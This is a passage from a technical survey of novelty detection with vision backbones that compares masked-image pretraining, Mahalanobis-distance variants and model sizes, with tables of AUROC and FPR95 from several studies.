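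In the medical results, too, higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. A ViT-S detected novel images better than a ResNet-50 of similar size with every method, although the ResNet-50 classified more accurately on eight of the 11 sets. These tests are mostly far-OOD, since an X-ray looks nothing like a tissue slide, and every backbone had trained on its own ID data. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 would detect an unfamiliar disease in a familiar kind of scan.

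## Masked image modelling and masked autoencoders

Masked image modelling also trains on images alone, but the network learns to fill in hidden patches instead of matching two views of an image. The highest AUROC so far with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as novel, 98.3%, comes from a backbone pretrained this way. That result depends mostly on two later stages of training on labels, without which the same detector does worse than chance.

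### Predicting pixels or codes

Let $x_i$ be the pixels of patch $i$ and $M$ the set of hidden patches. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Meta published in 2021, hides three quarters of the patches at random. With a ViT-B/16, the encoder processes only 49 of an image's 196 patches. A small decoder, which developers discard after training, then predicts the pixels $\hat x_i$ of the hidden patches. The loss is the average squared error:

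$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat x_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

BEiT, published by Microsoft the same year, predicts codes instead of pixels. A separate network, the tokenizer, first assigns each patch one of 8,192 codes, which work like words in a vocabulary. If $c_i$ is the code of patch $i$ and $x^M$ is the image with the patches in $M$ hidden, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BEiT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(c_i \mid x^M)$$

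BEiT and its successor, BEiTv2, are trained with a classification loss in which the label for each hidden patch is a code from a tokenizer. BEiT uses the tokenizer from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. BEiTv2 uses a tokenizer trained to reproduce CLIP's features, so its codes carry some of what CLIP learned from captions.

Neither MAE nor BEiT compares one image with another during pretraining. Their losses also set no target for the whole-image vector that most novelty detectors use.

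### The shortcut argument

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that masked image modelling suits novelty detection better than pretraining with labels. A classifier only has to find patterns that separate its classes, so it learns shortcuts. Their follow-up, *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the cats' pointed ears and therefore mistakes a fox for a cat. Filling in hidden patches also requires knowledge of the rest of the animal. In their view, the network then learns how ID images are distributed, and novel images stand out.

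The cited evidence for shortcuts is research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a secret trigger to some training images and the network later relies on it. This research shows that classifiers can depend on a planted pattern, but not that ordinary training with labels harms novelty detection.

The second half of the argument also has a gap. Li and colleagues used a BEiT backbone pretrained to fill in masked patches of ImageNet-21k images, and never trained it to fill in CIFAR-100 images. Any distribution it learned from this pretraining is that of ImageNet-21k, which also covers the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Masked pretraining therefore does not explain why the backbone would treat CIFAR-10 as novel.

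### What each training stage contributes

In the full recipe, the backbone first learns to fill in masked patches of ImageNet-21k images, then to predict ImageNet-21k labels, and finally to predict the labels of the ID data. Li and colleagues tested the backbone with and without the two labelled stages, using the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID features. The table gives AUROC for four of their tests. ImageNet-30 is a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

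| Training after the masked stage | CIFAR-100 ID, CIFAR-10 novel | CIFAR-100 ID, house numbers novel | CIFAR-10 ID, CIFAR-100 novel | ImageNet-30 ID, flowers novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 48.4% | 62.9% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 62.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| ID labels | 83.7% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Both | 98.3% | 96.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

An AUROC of 42.2% means that the detector usually scored CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. This can happen when novel images lie closer to the centre of the feature space than ID images. Suppose one feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both datasets, and its standard deviation is 1 for ID images and 0.8 for novel ones. Scoring by distance from the mean gives an AUROC of $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.8)$, or 43%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so its features may well be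 more spread out, but Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Masked pretraining followed by CIFAR-100 fine-tuning reaches 83.7%, about 12 points below the 95.5% of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B, which was pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels and no masking. Masking may still help when added to labels, since combining masked pretraining, ImageNet-21k labels and CIFAR-100 fine-tuning beats Fort and colleagues' ViT-B by 2.8 points.

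On ImageNet-30, the ImageNet-21k labels alone are enough, probably because they already include the ID classes. Features from the masked stage alone did well only when the novel images were scenes from the LSUN dataset, with an AUROC of 98.5% when CIFAR-10 was ID and 96.0% when CIFAR-100 was ID. These scenes may differ from CIFAR photographs in simple visual properties such as texture and sharpness, which a network needs to fill in patches.

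### Why the features need further training

Filling in masked patches requires information about colour, lighting, pose and background. Two photographs of huskies require different features if one dog is on snow and the other is on a sofa, and the loss does not push those features closer together. The features may contain enough information to identify a husky, but most of their variation comes from other properties of the image.

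This weakens distance scores. In the cats and dogs example, a novel animal at 6 on $z_1$ has a squared distance of $4^2/1 = 16$ from the cat mean, so the Mahalanobis distance flags it. If pose and lighting raise the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 4, the squared distance falls to $4^2/4^2 = 1$ and the detector accepts the animal. Training with labels reverses this by making the classes tighter.

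The further training doesn't always need class names. In one-class detection, one class is ID and all the others are novel, so every training image has the same label. Li and colleagues tested this setting on each class of ImageNet-30 without using the ImageNet-21k labels, and fine-tuning on the single label raised average AUROC from 75.2% to 92.0%. This gain is surprising because a classifier with one label is always right. They used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability slightly below 100%, so the loss never reaches zero and training continues. The training probably helps by pushing all ID images towards the same output, but they did not measure its effect on the features.

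### Masked modelling against other objectives

Li and colleagues also compared masked modelling with classification and with the contrastive method MoCo v3. Their masked model had been through all three stages. The table also includes the version without ImageNet-21k labels.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 ID, CIFAR-10 novel | CIFAR-100 ID, house numbers novel | CIFAR-10 ID, CIFAR-100 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
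| Classification | 93.5% | 78.0% | 98.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 72.8% | 78.8% | 92.4% |
| Masked, with ImageNet-21k labels | 98.3% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Masked, without ImageNet-21k labels | 83.7% | 93.7% | 94.6% |

They do not state whether MoCo v3 was also trained on ImageNet-21k labels. If it was, masked modelling leads it by 25.5 points in the first column. If it was not, the fair comparison is with the last row, and the lead is 10.9 points. Masked modelling is ahead either way, but labels could account for more than half of the 25.5-point lead.

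The advantage of masked modelling over classification also depends on the ID data. With ImageNet-30, masked modelling averaged 98.9% over seven novel sets and classification averaged 98.8%. The only large gap in the table, on house numbers, shows that the masked recipe can avoid some far-OOD failures.

Li and colleagues also claim to beat detectors that receive examples of the novel classes. With CIFAR-10 as ID, their model reached 99.41%, compared with 99.29% for Fort and colleagues' R50+ViT-B with ten examples per novel class. The claim does not hold in the harder direction, where Fort and colleagues' model reached 98.7% with only one example per class.

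### Which score works best

After all three stages, the distance-based score did best. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as novel, Li and colleagues report the following AUROCs:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 81.1% |
| GradNorm (based on the size of the loss gradient) | 87.7% |
| Energy | 93.5% |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.3% |

The softmax result may belong to a different network. Li and colleagues' softmax figures are identical on every dataset to those they list elsewhere for an older baseline, alongside the published results of other methods. It would also be odd for the maximum softmax to score 13 points below the entropy when both are computed from the same probabilities. The 4.8-point gap between the Mahalanobis distance and energy is a safer estimate of how much the distance score helps.

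### MOODv2

The follow-up, *MOODv2* by Li and colleagues, used larger images and compared five ViT-B backbones with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data. BEiT and BEiTv2 were pretrained with masked modelling, and the other three with classification, MoCo v3 and DINOv2. All five were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k labels, so the results do not reflect masked pretraining alone. The table gives AUROC averaged over OpenImages-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O for four of the nine scores.

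| Score | Classification | MoCo v3 | DINOv2 | BEiTv2 | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.8% | 76.9% | 51.8% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Energy | 65.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.4% | 81.3% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| ViM | 77.7% | 72.1% | 61.3% | 95.4% | 95.7% |

BEiT's best score beats the best result without masked pretraining by 14.3 points. Li and colleagues also conclude that masked pretraining makes the choice of score less important. The scores do vary less on BEiT than on the classification backbone, but the choice still matters, since switching from the maximum softmax to ViM cuts the share of misranked pairs from 11.0% to 4.3%.

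The three competitors did much worse in *MOODv2* than in other researchers' tests. Fine-tuned DINOv2 had an AUROC of 62.1% on iNaturalist with the maximum softmax score, while Zhao and colleagues measured 94.8% for their own fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT-B. One possible cause is that the public DINOv2 models use 14-pixel patches, whereas *MOODv2* describes all five backbones as having 16-pixel patches.

The classification backbone also looks too weak. On OpenImages-O, its best FPR95 in *MOODv2* was 60.4%, but Rozumnyi and colleagues got 9.8% from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, using the best of 21 scores. That is better than the 13.6% *MOODv2* reports for BEiT with ViM. BEiT with labelled training is a good backbone for novelty detection, but its 14.3-point lead reflects weak baselines more than a benefit from masking.

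Li and colleagues ran a second test with CIFAR-10 as ID and the same four novel sets, without fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. With ViM, all five backbones had an AUROC above 99.6%, and DINOv2 tied with BEiT at 99.98%. The test is too easy to show differences between the objectives, because CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images look blurry when enlarged and placed beside full-size photographs. The maximum softmax did badly on all five backbones, with AUROCs from 47.3% to 76.6%. The classifier was trained on the ImageNet classes, so a sharp photograph of a plant could get a higher maximum softmax than a blurry CIFAR-10 truck.

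*MOODv2* also shows images that a masked model has filled in. The model reconstructs ImageNet photographs well, but gives textures the lighting and shadows of natural scenes and makes sketches smoother and brighter. These examples suggest that reconstruction error could itself serve as a novelty score, but *MOODv2* instead applies ViM to the features of the fine-tuned encoder.

### Recent tests of frozen masked features

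Frozen MAE features did poorly in two comparisons from 2025. In Zhao and colleagues' test of frozen backbones, DINOv2 beat MAE and four other models. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* compared backbones for anomaly detection, which means finding defects and other irregularities after training on normal images only. MAE gave the worst results, which the paper attributes to the known weakness of masked autoencoders without fine-tuning. It lists an accuracy of 68.0% for MAE and 84.5% for DINOv2, the usual figures for a linear classifier on frozen ViT-B features.

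BEiT shows the same weakness. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as novel, the label-free Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 62.9% after masked pretraining alone. Barkley and colleagues measured 95.2% on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B. DINOv2's training also hides patches, but it adds a loss on the whole image that MAE and BEiT lack, so hiding patches is not the problem in itself.

Some of the missing information may be in earlier layers. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested this on 38 frozen backbones in *Representation Trajectories Matter* (2026). They used ID images and their labels to train a small network that predicts how an image's features change from one layer to the next, relative to the average for its class. A large prediction error suggests a novel image. Adding this error to the Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3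 points on average. With nearest neighbours, the average reduction was 8.8 points. These averages cover many kinds of pretraining, so the benefit for a masked backbone could be larger or smaller.

### Does a better objective replace a larger model?

Li and colleagues conclude that a good pretraining objective removes the need for a larger model. They base this on a single ViT with masked pretraining, which scored 98.3%, compared with 96.2% for Fort and colleagues' R50+ViT-B. Li and colleagues describe the R50+ViT-B as having twice the size and testing time of a plain ViT.

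However, their backbone was a ViT-L, with 24 layers and 1,024 features, while Fort and colleagues' ViT-B had 12 layers and 768 features. A ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many parameters as a ViT-B, so it is also larger than the R50+ViT-B. The winning model therefore had a different objective and more parameters than its rival, and it received labelled training in addition to masked pretraining. Testing the claim would require running the same three stages at several sizes, which neither the 2023 paper nor *MOODv2* does.

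## Why some features suit distances and others suit confidence

The Mahalanobis distance is among the best scores on some backbones and among the worst on others, and the pretraining objective alone does not predict which. Its performance varies largely because it assumes a particular shape for the ID features, and many training recipes produce a different one. The most common problem is that feature vectors vary too much in length, which is simple to correct. With this correction, the Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum logit on all 44 backbones in the largest comparison.

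### What the distance assumes

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance matrix, so every class has the same spread in any given direction. Müller and Hein tested both assumptions in *Mahalanobis++*. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. It classifies ImageNet-1k with 87.1% accuracy, but its FPR95 on NINCO with the Mahalanobis distance is 58.2%. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same labels is less accurate (84.5%) but has an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

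The length of feature vectors gives a quick test of the Gaussian assumption. If a class has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of its feature vectors averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu \rVert^2$, and with many features it stays close to that average. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each had a variance of 1 within the class, and the class mean had a squared length of 1,024, the vectors' lengths would average about 45, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 2%.

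Müller and Hein sampled from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, and the samples varied little in length, as expected. The real feature vectors varied much more in length, both within and between classes, and their lengths had a long tail. Extreme values along individual directions in the feature space were also more common than in a Gaussian. The ViT-B/16's features were close to Gaussian on both tests.

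One test of whether classes share a covariance rescaled the features so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction, then measured how far each class's own variance was from 1 in random directions. The mean squared difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 51% ($\sqrt{0.26} \approx 0.51$). For the ViT-B/16, the mean squared difference was 0.05, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 22%.

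Uneven feature lengths can cause this mismatch. Suppose the average length of a feature vector is 5 for sparrows and 20 for trucks. In some direction perpendicular to both class means, each class's standard deviation is a tenth of its average length, so 0.5 for sparrows and 2 for trucks. With equal numbers of each, the shared variance in that direction is $(0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125$.

A novel bird that matches the average sparrow except for a shift of 1.5 in that direction is three sparrow standard deviations from the sparrow mean, but the shift adds only $1.5^2/2.125 = 1.1$ to its squared distance. A truck one standard deviation from the average truck adds $2^2/2.125 = 1.9$, so an ordinary truck looks more novel than the bird.

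### How length drives the score

On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or novel. Müller and Hein confirmed that length was the cause by multiplying the vectors of the novel NINCO images by a constant while leaving the ImageNet vectors unchanged. Doubling the novel vectors reduced FPR95 to zero, and halving them raised it to 100%. The detector still accepted every novel image as ID when the multiplier was zero, which makes all the novel vectors zero.

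As a vector gets longer in a fixed direction, its squared distance from any class mean eventually grows with the square of its length. As it shrinks toward zero, its distance from the nearest class mean approaches the origin's. On this backbone, ID training images have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class means, because each of the 1,024 directions contributes 1 on average. Images with very long vectors probably push the 95% cut-off higher still, and the origin falls within that cut-off.

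Plain-colour images contain little variation, so they often produce small activations in the network and a short feature vector. This probably explains why a ConvNeXt-B with the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image in Bitterwolf and colleagues' unit tests as familiar.

Vector length is not a reliable guide to novelty, although some detectors treat a short vector as a sign of it. Noise and plain colours tend to have shorter vectors than ImageNet photographs, but Müller and Hein found that NINCO photographs often have longer ones.

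### Scaling every vector to length one

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, first divides every feature vector by its length. The detector computes the class means and the shared covariance from the scaled training vectors, and it scales each test vector too. In the example with sparrows and trucks, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the chosen direction. The novel bird's shift becomes 0.29, which adds about 8 to its squared distance, while the ordinary truck's shift adds about 1 to its own.

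Scaling lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as for the ViT-B/16 without scaling. The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected also came from more classes, 728 instead of 634. With a perfect fit, these rejections would be spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, so the increase suggests that the shared covariance treats the classes more equally after scaling.

The table gives the class-variance mismatch for eight backbones with pretraining beyond ImageNet-1k, and their average FPR95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures. "Augreg", "augreg2" and "miil" are three training recipes for ViT-B/16.

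| Backbone | Mismatch, plain | Mismatch, unit length | Mahalanobis, plain | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg2) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (miil) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
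| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |

Scaling helped every backbone in the table except the augreg ViT, which already had little mismatch. However, the mismatch does not predict the error. ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B have more than four times the mismatch of the augreg ViT but about the same error, so fitting the Gaussian assumptions is only part of what makes a backbone good at detection.

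The two ViTs tagged augreg and augreg2 were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint with different learning rates and data augmentation. The augreg2 model is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its Mahalanobis error is more than twice as high. The pretraining objective, pretraining data and architecture are identical, so fine-tuning alone can determine whether a backbone works well with the plain Mahalanobis distance. Scaling closed 16 points of the 28-point gap in error, so the other 12 must have another cause.

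### Results over 44 backbones

Müller and Hein tested 44 public backbones, including convolutional networks, Transformers and an MLP-Mixer, with and without extra pretraining data. The table gives the average FPR95 over all 44.

| Score | Average of five sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
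| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Scaling the feature vectors to unit length improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 backbones. On 30 backbones, the scaled distance was the best of all the scores tested. The nearest-neighbour score also uses unit-length vectors but averages 14 points worse than the scaled distance, so the covariance weighting is useful once the lengths are equal. The maximum logit beat the unscaled Mahalanobis distance on eight backbones, including two SwinV2 and two CLIP models, but it never beat the scaled version.

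The largest gain was on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels, where the Mahalanobis error fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Scaling hurt only three backbones: two augreg ViTs and an ordinary ResNet-50. On the ordinary ResNet-50, it lowered the error on NINCO from 69.9% to 61.0% but raised the average error on the three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. Length was apparently useful for detecting far inputs with that network, and scaling removed it.

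Using unit-length vectors improved detection most on synthetic images. With the plain distance, a ConvNeXtV2 failed five of the 17 unit tests, a SwinV2 ten and a CLIP ViT 14, but all three passed every test with unit-length vectors. Gains were also consistent but smaller with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, where the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

### Predicting the error from ID data alone

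An operator choosing a backbone usually has many ID images and few novel ones, so it would help to predict detection errors from the ID features. Janiak and colleagues looked for a measurement that could do this, using about twenty backbones. They compared FPR95 with ten summaries of how variance is spread over directions, which they computed for the overall, within-class and between-class covariance. They also measured the dimension of the feature space.

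Two measurements mattered most. One is the within-class spectral slope, $s$, which describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to $\log \lambda_i$ against $i$, where $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the sorted variances. If the variance halves every 50 directions, the slope has a magnitude of 0.014. A steeper slope means that the images of a class differ from each other in fewer ways.

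Local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, estimates in how many directions the data actually vary around a typical point. A feature vector may have 768 numbers while its neighbours lie close to a much lower-dimensional surface. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid it takes in eight times as many. The estimate uses this growth. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and $k = 50$, then

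$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

averaged over the ID images. In $m$ dimensions, $r_j$ is about $r_k (j/k)^{1/m}$, so the average logarithm is about $-1/m$ and the formula returns roughly $m$.

Janiak and colleagues report that the product $m|s|$ strongly predicts FPR95 for the plain, relative and label-free Mahalanobis distances. They reason that the tightness of the classes and the number of directions in which the data vary can compensate for each other. When the data vary in many directions, a novel image has more ways to stand out, so a detector can work with looser classes than it needs when the data vary in few.

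The direction of the relationship is less clear. This reasoning implies that a larger product should help, but they describe lower values as better in their plot. The product also came from a search over dozens of measurements on a small set of related backbones, so it may predict well only by chance. It needs to be tested on backbones that were not used in the search.

Janiak and colleagues also give a reason why the slope should matter. The Mahalanobis distance gives small-variance directions the most weight, so when the variances differ widely, ID images that are equally far from their class means can get very different scores. They tested this by randomly rotating the differences between feature vectors and class means, which changes the directions of these differences but not their lengths. The rotation changed how much the effect of the weighting varied across ID images, as this account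 predicts.

### An adjustable normalisation

Scaling to unit length discards length entirely, which hurts backbones where length was harmless or useful. Janiak and colleagues therefore let the amount of scaling vary:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^\beta}$$

Dividing a feature vector $z$ by $\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z \rVert^{1-\beta}$. For two vectors of lengths 10 and 40, $\beta = 0$ leaves the lengths unchanged, $\beta = 0.5$ changes them to 3.2 and 6.3, and $\beta = 1$ makes both 1, as in Mahalanobis++. At $\beta = 2$ the order reverses, with lengths of 0.1 and 0.025. Negative values exaggerate the difference, so at $\beta = -1$ the lengths are 100 and 1,600.

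The best $\beta$ varied widely between backbones and between novel test sets for the same backbone. An operator who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like can't tune $\beta$ on them, so they choose it using ID images. They compute $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25, average the results at the two ends of the range, and pick the value in between whose $m|s|$ is furthest from that average. At this value, $m|s|$ usually has a peak, but for some backbones it has a trough.

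Choosing $\beta$ improved only slightly on unit-length vectors. Averaged over twelve backbones and the five test sets, FPR95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with unit-length vectors and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The method is most useful on backbones where unit length increases FPR95. On a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, unit length raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 25.3%. On EVA02-L, however, the chosen $\beta$ gave 40.2%, worse than both no scaling (37.0%) and unit length (37.8%).

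Predictions from ID geometry are still limited. Janiak and colleagues fitted a formula separately for each backbone, using the dimension, the slope and how far the log-variances depart from a straight line to predict how much the scores of ID images vary at each $\beta$. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured variability was only 0.54.

### Which pretraining suits which score

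The table gives Janiak and colleagues' average FPR95 over the five test sets for the same twelve backbones. It also lists the pretraining each backbone had before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k labels, and "none" marks backbones trained on those labels from the start.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Softmax | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
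| ViT-B/16 | none | 56.5% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 21k labels | 53.7% | 40.7% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 21k labels | 44.8% | 29.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| DeiT3-B | none | 55.0% | 59.2% | 47.5% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 21k labels | 56.7% | 64.3% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| DeiT3-L | 21k labels | 58.1% | 65.9% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 34.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 55.2% | 65.3% | 41.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
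| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captions, 12k labels | 49.0% | 51.9% | 32.5% | 33.5% | 27.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captions, 12k labels | 45.0% | 43.6% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| BEiTv2-B | masked patches | 52.2% | 50.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| EVA02-B | masked patches | 53.2% | 55.3% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| EVA02-B | masked patches, 21k labels | 53.0% | 58.9% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 38.2% |
| Average | | 52.7% | 53.0% | 40.1% | 37.2% | 36.0% |

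The Mahalanobis distance beats both confidence-based scores on every backbone, by more than 15 points on average. Its lead over the maximum logit is 27 to 29 points on the two DeiT3 models with extra labels and 14 to 25 points on the CLIP models, but only about five points on the three ViTs. On the ViT-L/16, the maximum logit scores 29.8%, better than nearest neighbours.

The size of the lead doesn't follow the pretraining objective. The ViTs and the DeiT3 models both learned from labels but are at opposite ends of the range, and the CLIP and masked models are mostly in between. The three ViTs share the augreg recipe, which also produces the well-behaved feature lengths that Müller and Hein found. The final training on ImageNet-1k labels may also have replaced much of the structure that each objective produced, so the table is better evidence about complete training recipes than about objectives.

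### Where the measurements disagree

Some of these numbers differ greatly between the two studies. Both use the same five test sets and, judging by their names, at least seven of the same checkpoints. Each cell of the table gives the number from Müller and Hein first, then the one from Janiak and colleagues.

| Backbone | Accuracy | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
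| ViT-B/16, 21k labels | 84.5 / 78.5% | 34.6 / 40.7% | 25.7 / 35.7% | 28.3 / 38.7% |
| ViT-L/16, 21k labels | 85.8 / 83.6% | 30.0 / 29.8% | 21.0 / 25.3% | 23.9 / 28.2% |
| DeiT3-L, 21k labels | 87.7 / 85.7% | 46.9 / 65.9% | 34.9 / 36.6% | 30.1 / 34.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 12k labels | 86.2 / 85.4% | 37.2 / 51.9% | 43.2 / 33.5% | 28.1 / 27.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 12k labels | 88.2 / 86.1% | 26.5 / 43.6% | 28.2 / 29.7% | 22.4 / 27.1% |
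| EVA02-B, 21k labels | 88.7 / 82.2% | 28.8 / 58.9% | 25.5 / 40.8% | 21.0 / 38.2% |
| EVA02-L, 21k labels | 90.1 / 84.8% | 24.3 / 43.0% | 19.7 / 37.0% | 17.7 / 37.8% |

Janiak and colleagues report lower accuracy for all seven models, by as much as 6.5 points. Results for the maximum logit differ by more than 14 points on five of the seven, so the very wide leads for distances on DeiT3, CLIP and EVA02 are uncertain. Different image preprocessing is a plausible cause of these differences, since it would change both the accuracy and the features. A different classifier head could also explain some of the gap in the maximum logit.

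The CLIP ViT-B/16 matters most because researchers have disagreed about which scores suit CLIP. On this checkpoint, Müller and Hein found the maximum logit six points better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, while Janiak and colleagues found the maximum logit 18 points worse. Both groups tested the same checkpoint, so a difference between checkpoints can't fully explain the conflict. With unit-length vectors, the two groups' results for the distance agree to within half a point, at about 28%, and the distance beats the maximum logit in both. The same is true of the other six backbones.

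This also weakens Müller and Hein's 2024 hypothesis that CLIP's cosine-based loss produces features unsuited to feature-based scores. In their 2025 comparison, all three CLIP models and the SigLIP model did better with the unit-length Mahalanobis distance than with the maximum logit. The hypothesis came from failures on 74 fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, and those failures remain unexplained.

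Distances also did better in a third set of measurements, though less clearly on near-OOD inputs. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports an average FPR95 on a ViT-B/16 of 63.8% for the maximum softmax, 47.4% for nearest neighbours and 44.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On a Swin Transformer, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax clearly on far-OOD sets (30.8% against 49.3%) but only slightly on near-OOD sets (68.6% against 70.7%).

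### Backbones without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning

The ranking of scores changes on backbones not trained on ImageNet-1k labels. The table gives Janiak and colleagues' averages for four of them, with related fine-tuned models for BEiTv2 and EVA02 included for comparison.

| Backbone | Training | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
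| DINOv2 ViT-B | self-supervised only | 32.8% | 40.2% | 33.8% | 34.5% | 41.4% |
| EVA02-B | masked patches only | 39.5% | 54.7% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| EVA02-B | masked, 21k labels | 34.3% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| EVA02-B | masked, 21k and 1k labels | 58.9% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| BEiTv2-B | masked, 21k labels | 25.8% | 35.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| BEiTv2-B | masked, 1k labels | 50.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

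Without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning, the maximum logit beats the Mahalanobis distance on all four backbones, even when the vectors are scaled to unit length. These backbones have no classifier of their own for the thousand ID classes, so the logits presumably come from one trained on top of the features.

In the EVA02-B rows, fine-tuning raised the error of the maximum logit from 34.3% to 58.9% and lowered that of the Mahalanobis distance from 56.5% to 40.8%, which suggests that it reverses which score performs better. But Müller and Hein measured 28.8% for the maximum logit on what appears to be the same final checkpoint, which would mean that fine-tuning improved it. The benefit to the Mahalanobis distance is better supported, since both groups measured a final error well below 56.5%. A likely cause is that fine-tuning tends to push the class means further apart without making the classes more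 spread out, as Janiak and colleagues found.

No score is clearly best for frozen DINOv2. The relative distance, which helped the other frozen backbones, worsened its results by almost eight points, and the maximum logit beat nearest neighbours. Zhao and colleagues found nearest neighbours 12 points better than the maximum logit on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B, but two of their four test sets were scenes and none was NINCO or SSB-hard. On NINCO alone, Janiak and colleagues measured 37.2% for the maximum logit, 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 35.2% for ViM.

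## Whether detection keeps improving with model size

Larger backbones usually detect novelty better on hard photographs, and in the cleanest comparison the improvement doesn't slow up to ViT-L. On easier tests, they help little and sometimes hurt. Part of the benefit comes from larger models being better classifiers, which helps confidence-based scores more than distance-based ones.

### One backbone family at three sizes

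Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3 (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), which have about 22, 86 and 300 million parameters. Meta trained all three on the same images with the same 16-pixel patches. Barkley and colleagues kept the models frozen, so differences in fine-tuning can't affect the results. They fitted two label-free detectors to the features, the Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED, which scores how typical a vector is of the ID data.

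The table gives AUROC for both detectors. The ID data are ImageNet-200 for NINCO and SSB-hard, and CIFAR-10 for the other two tests.

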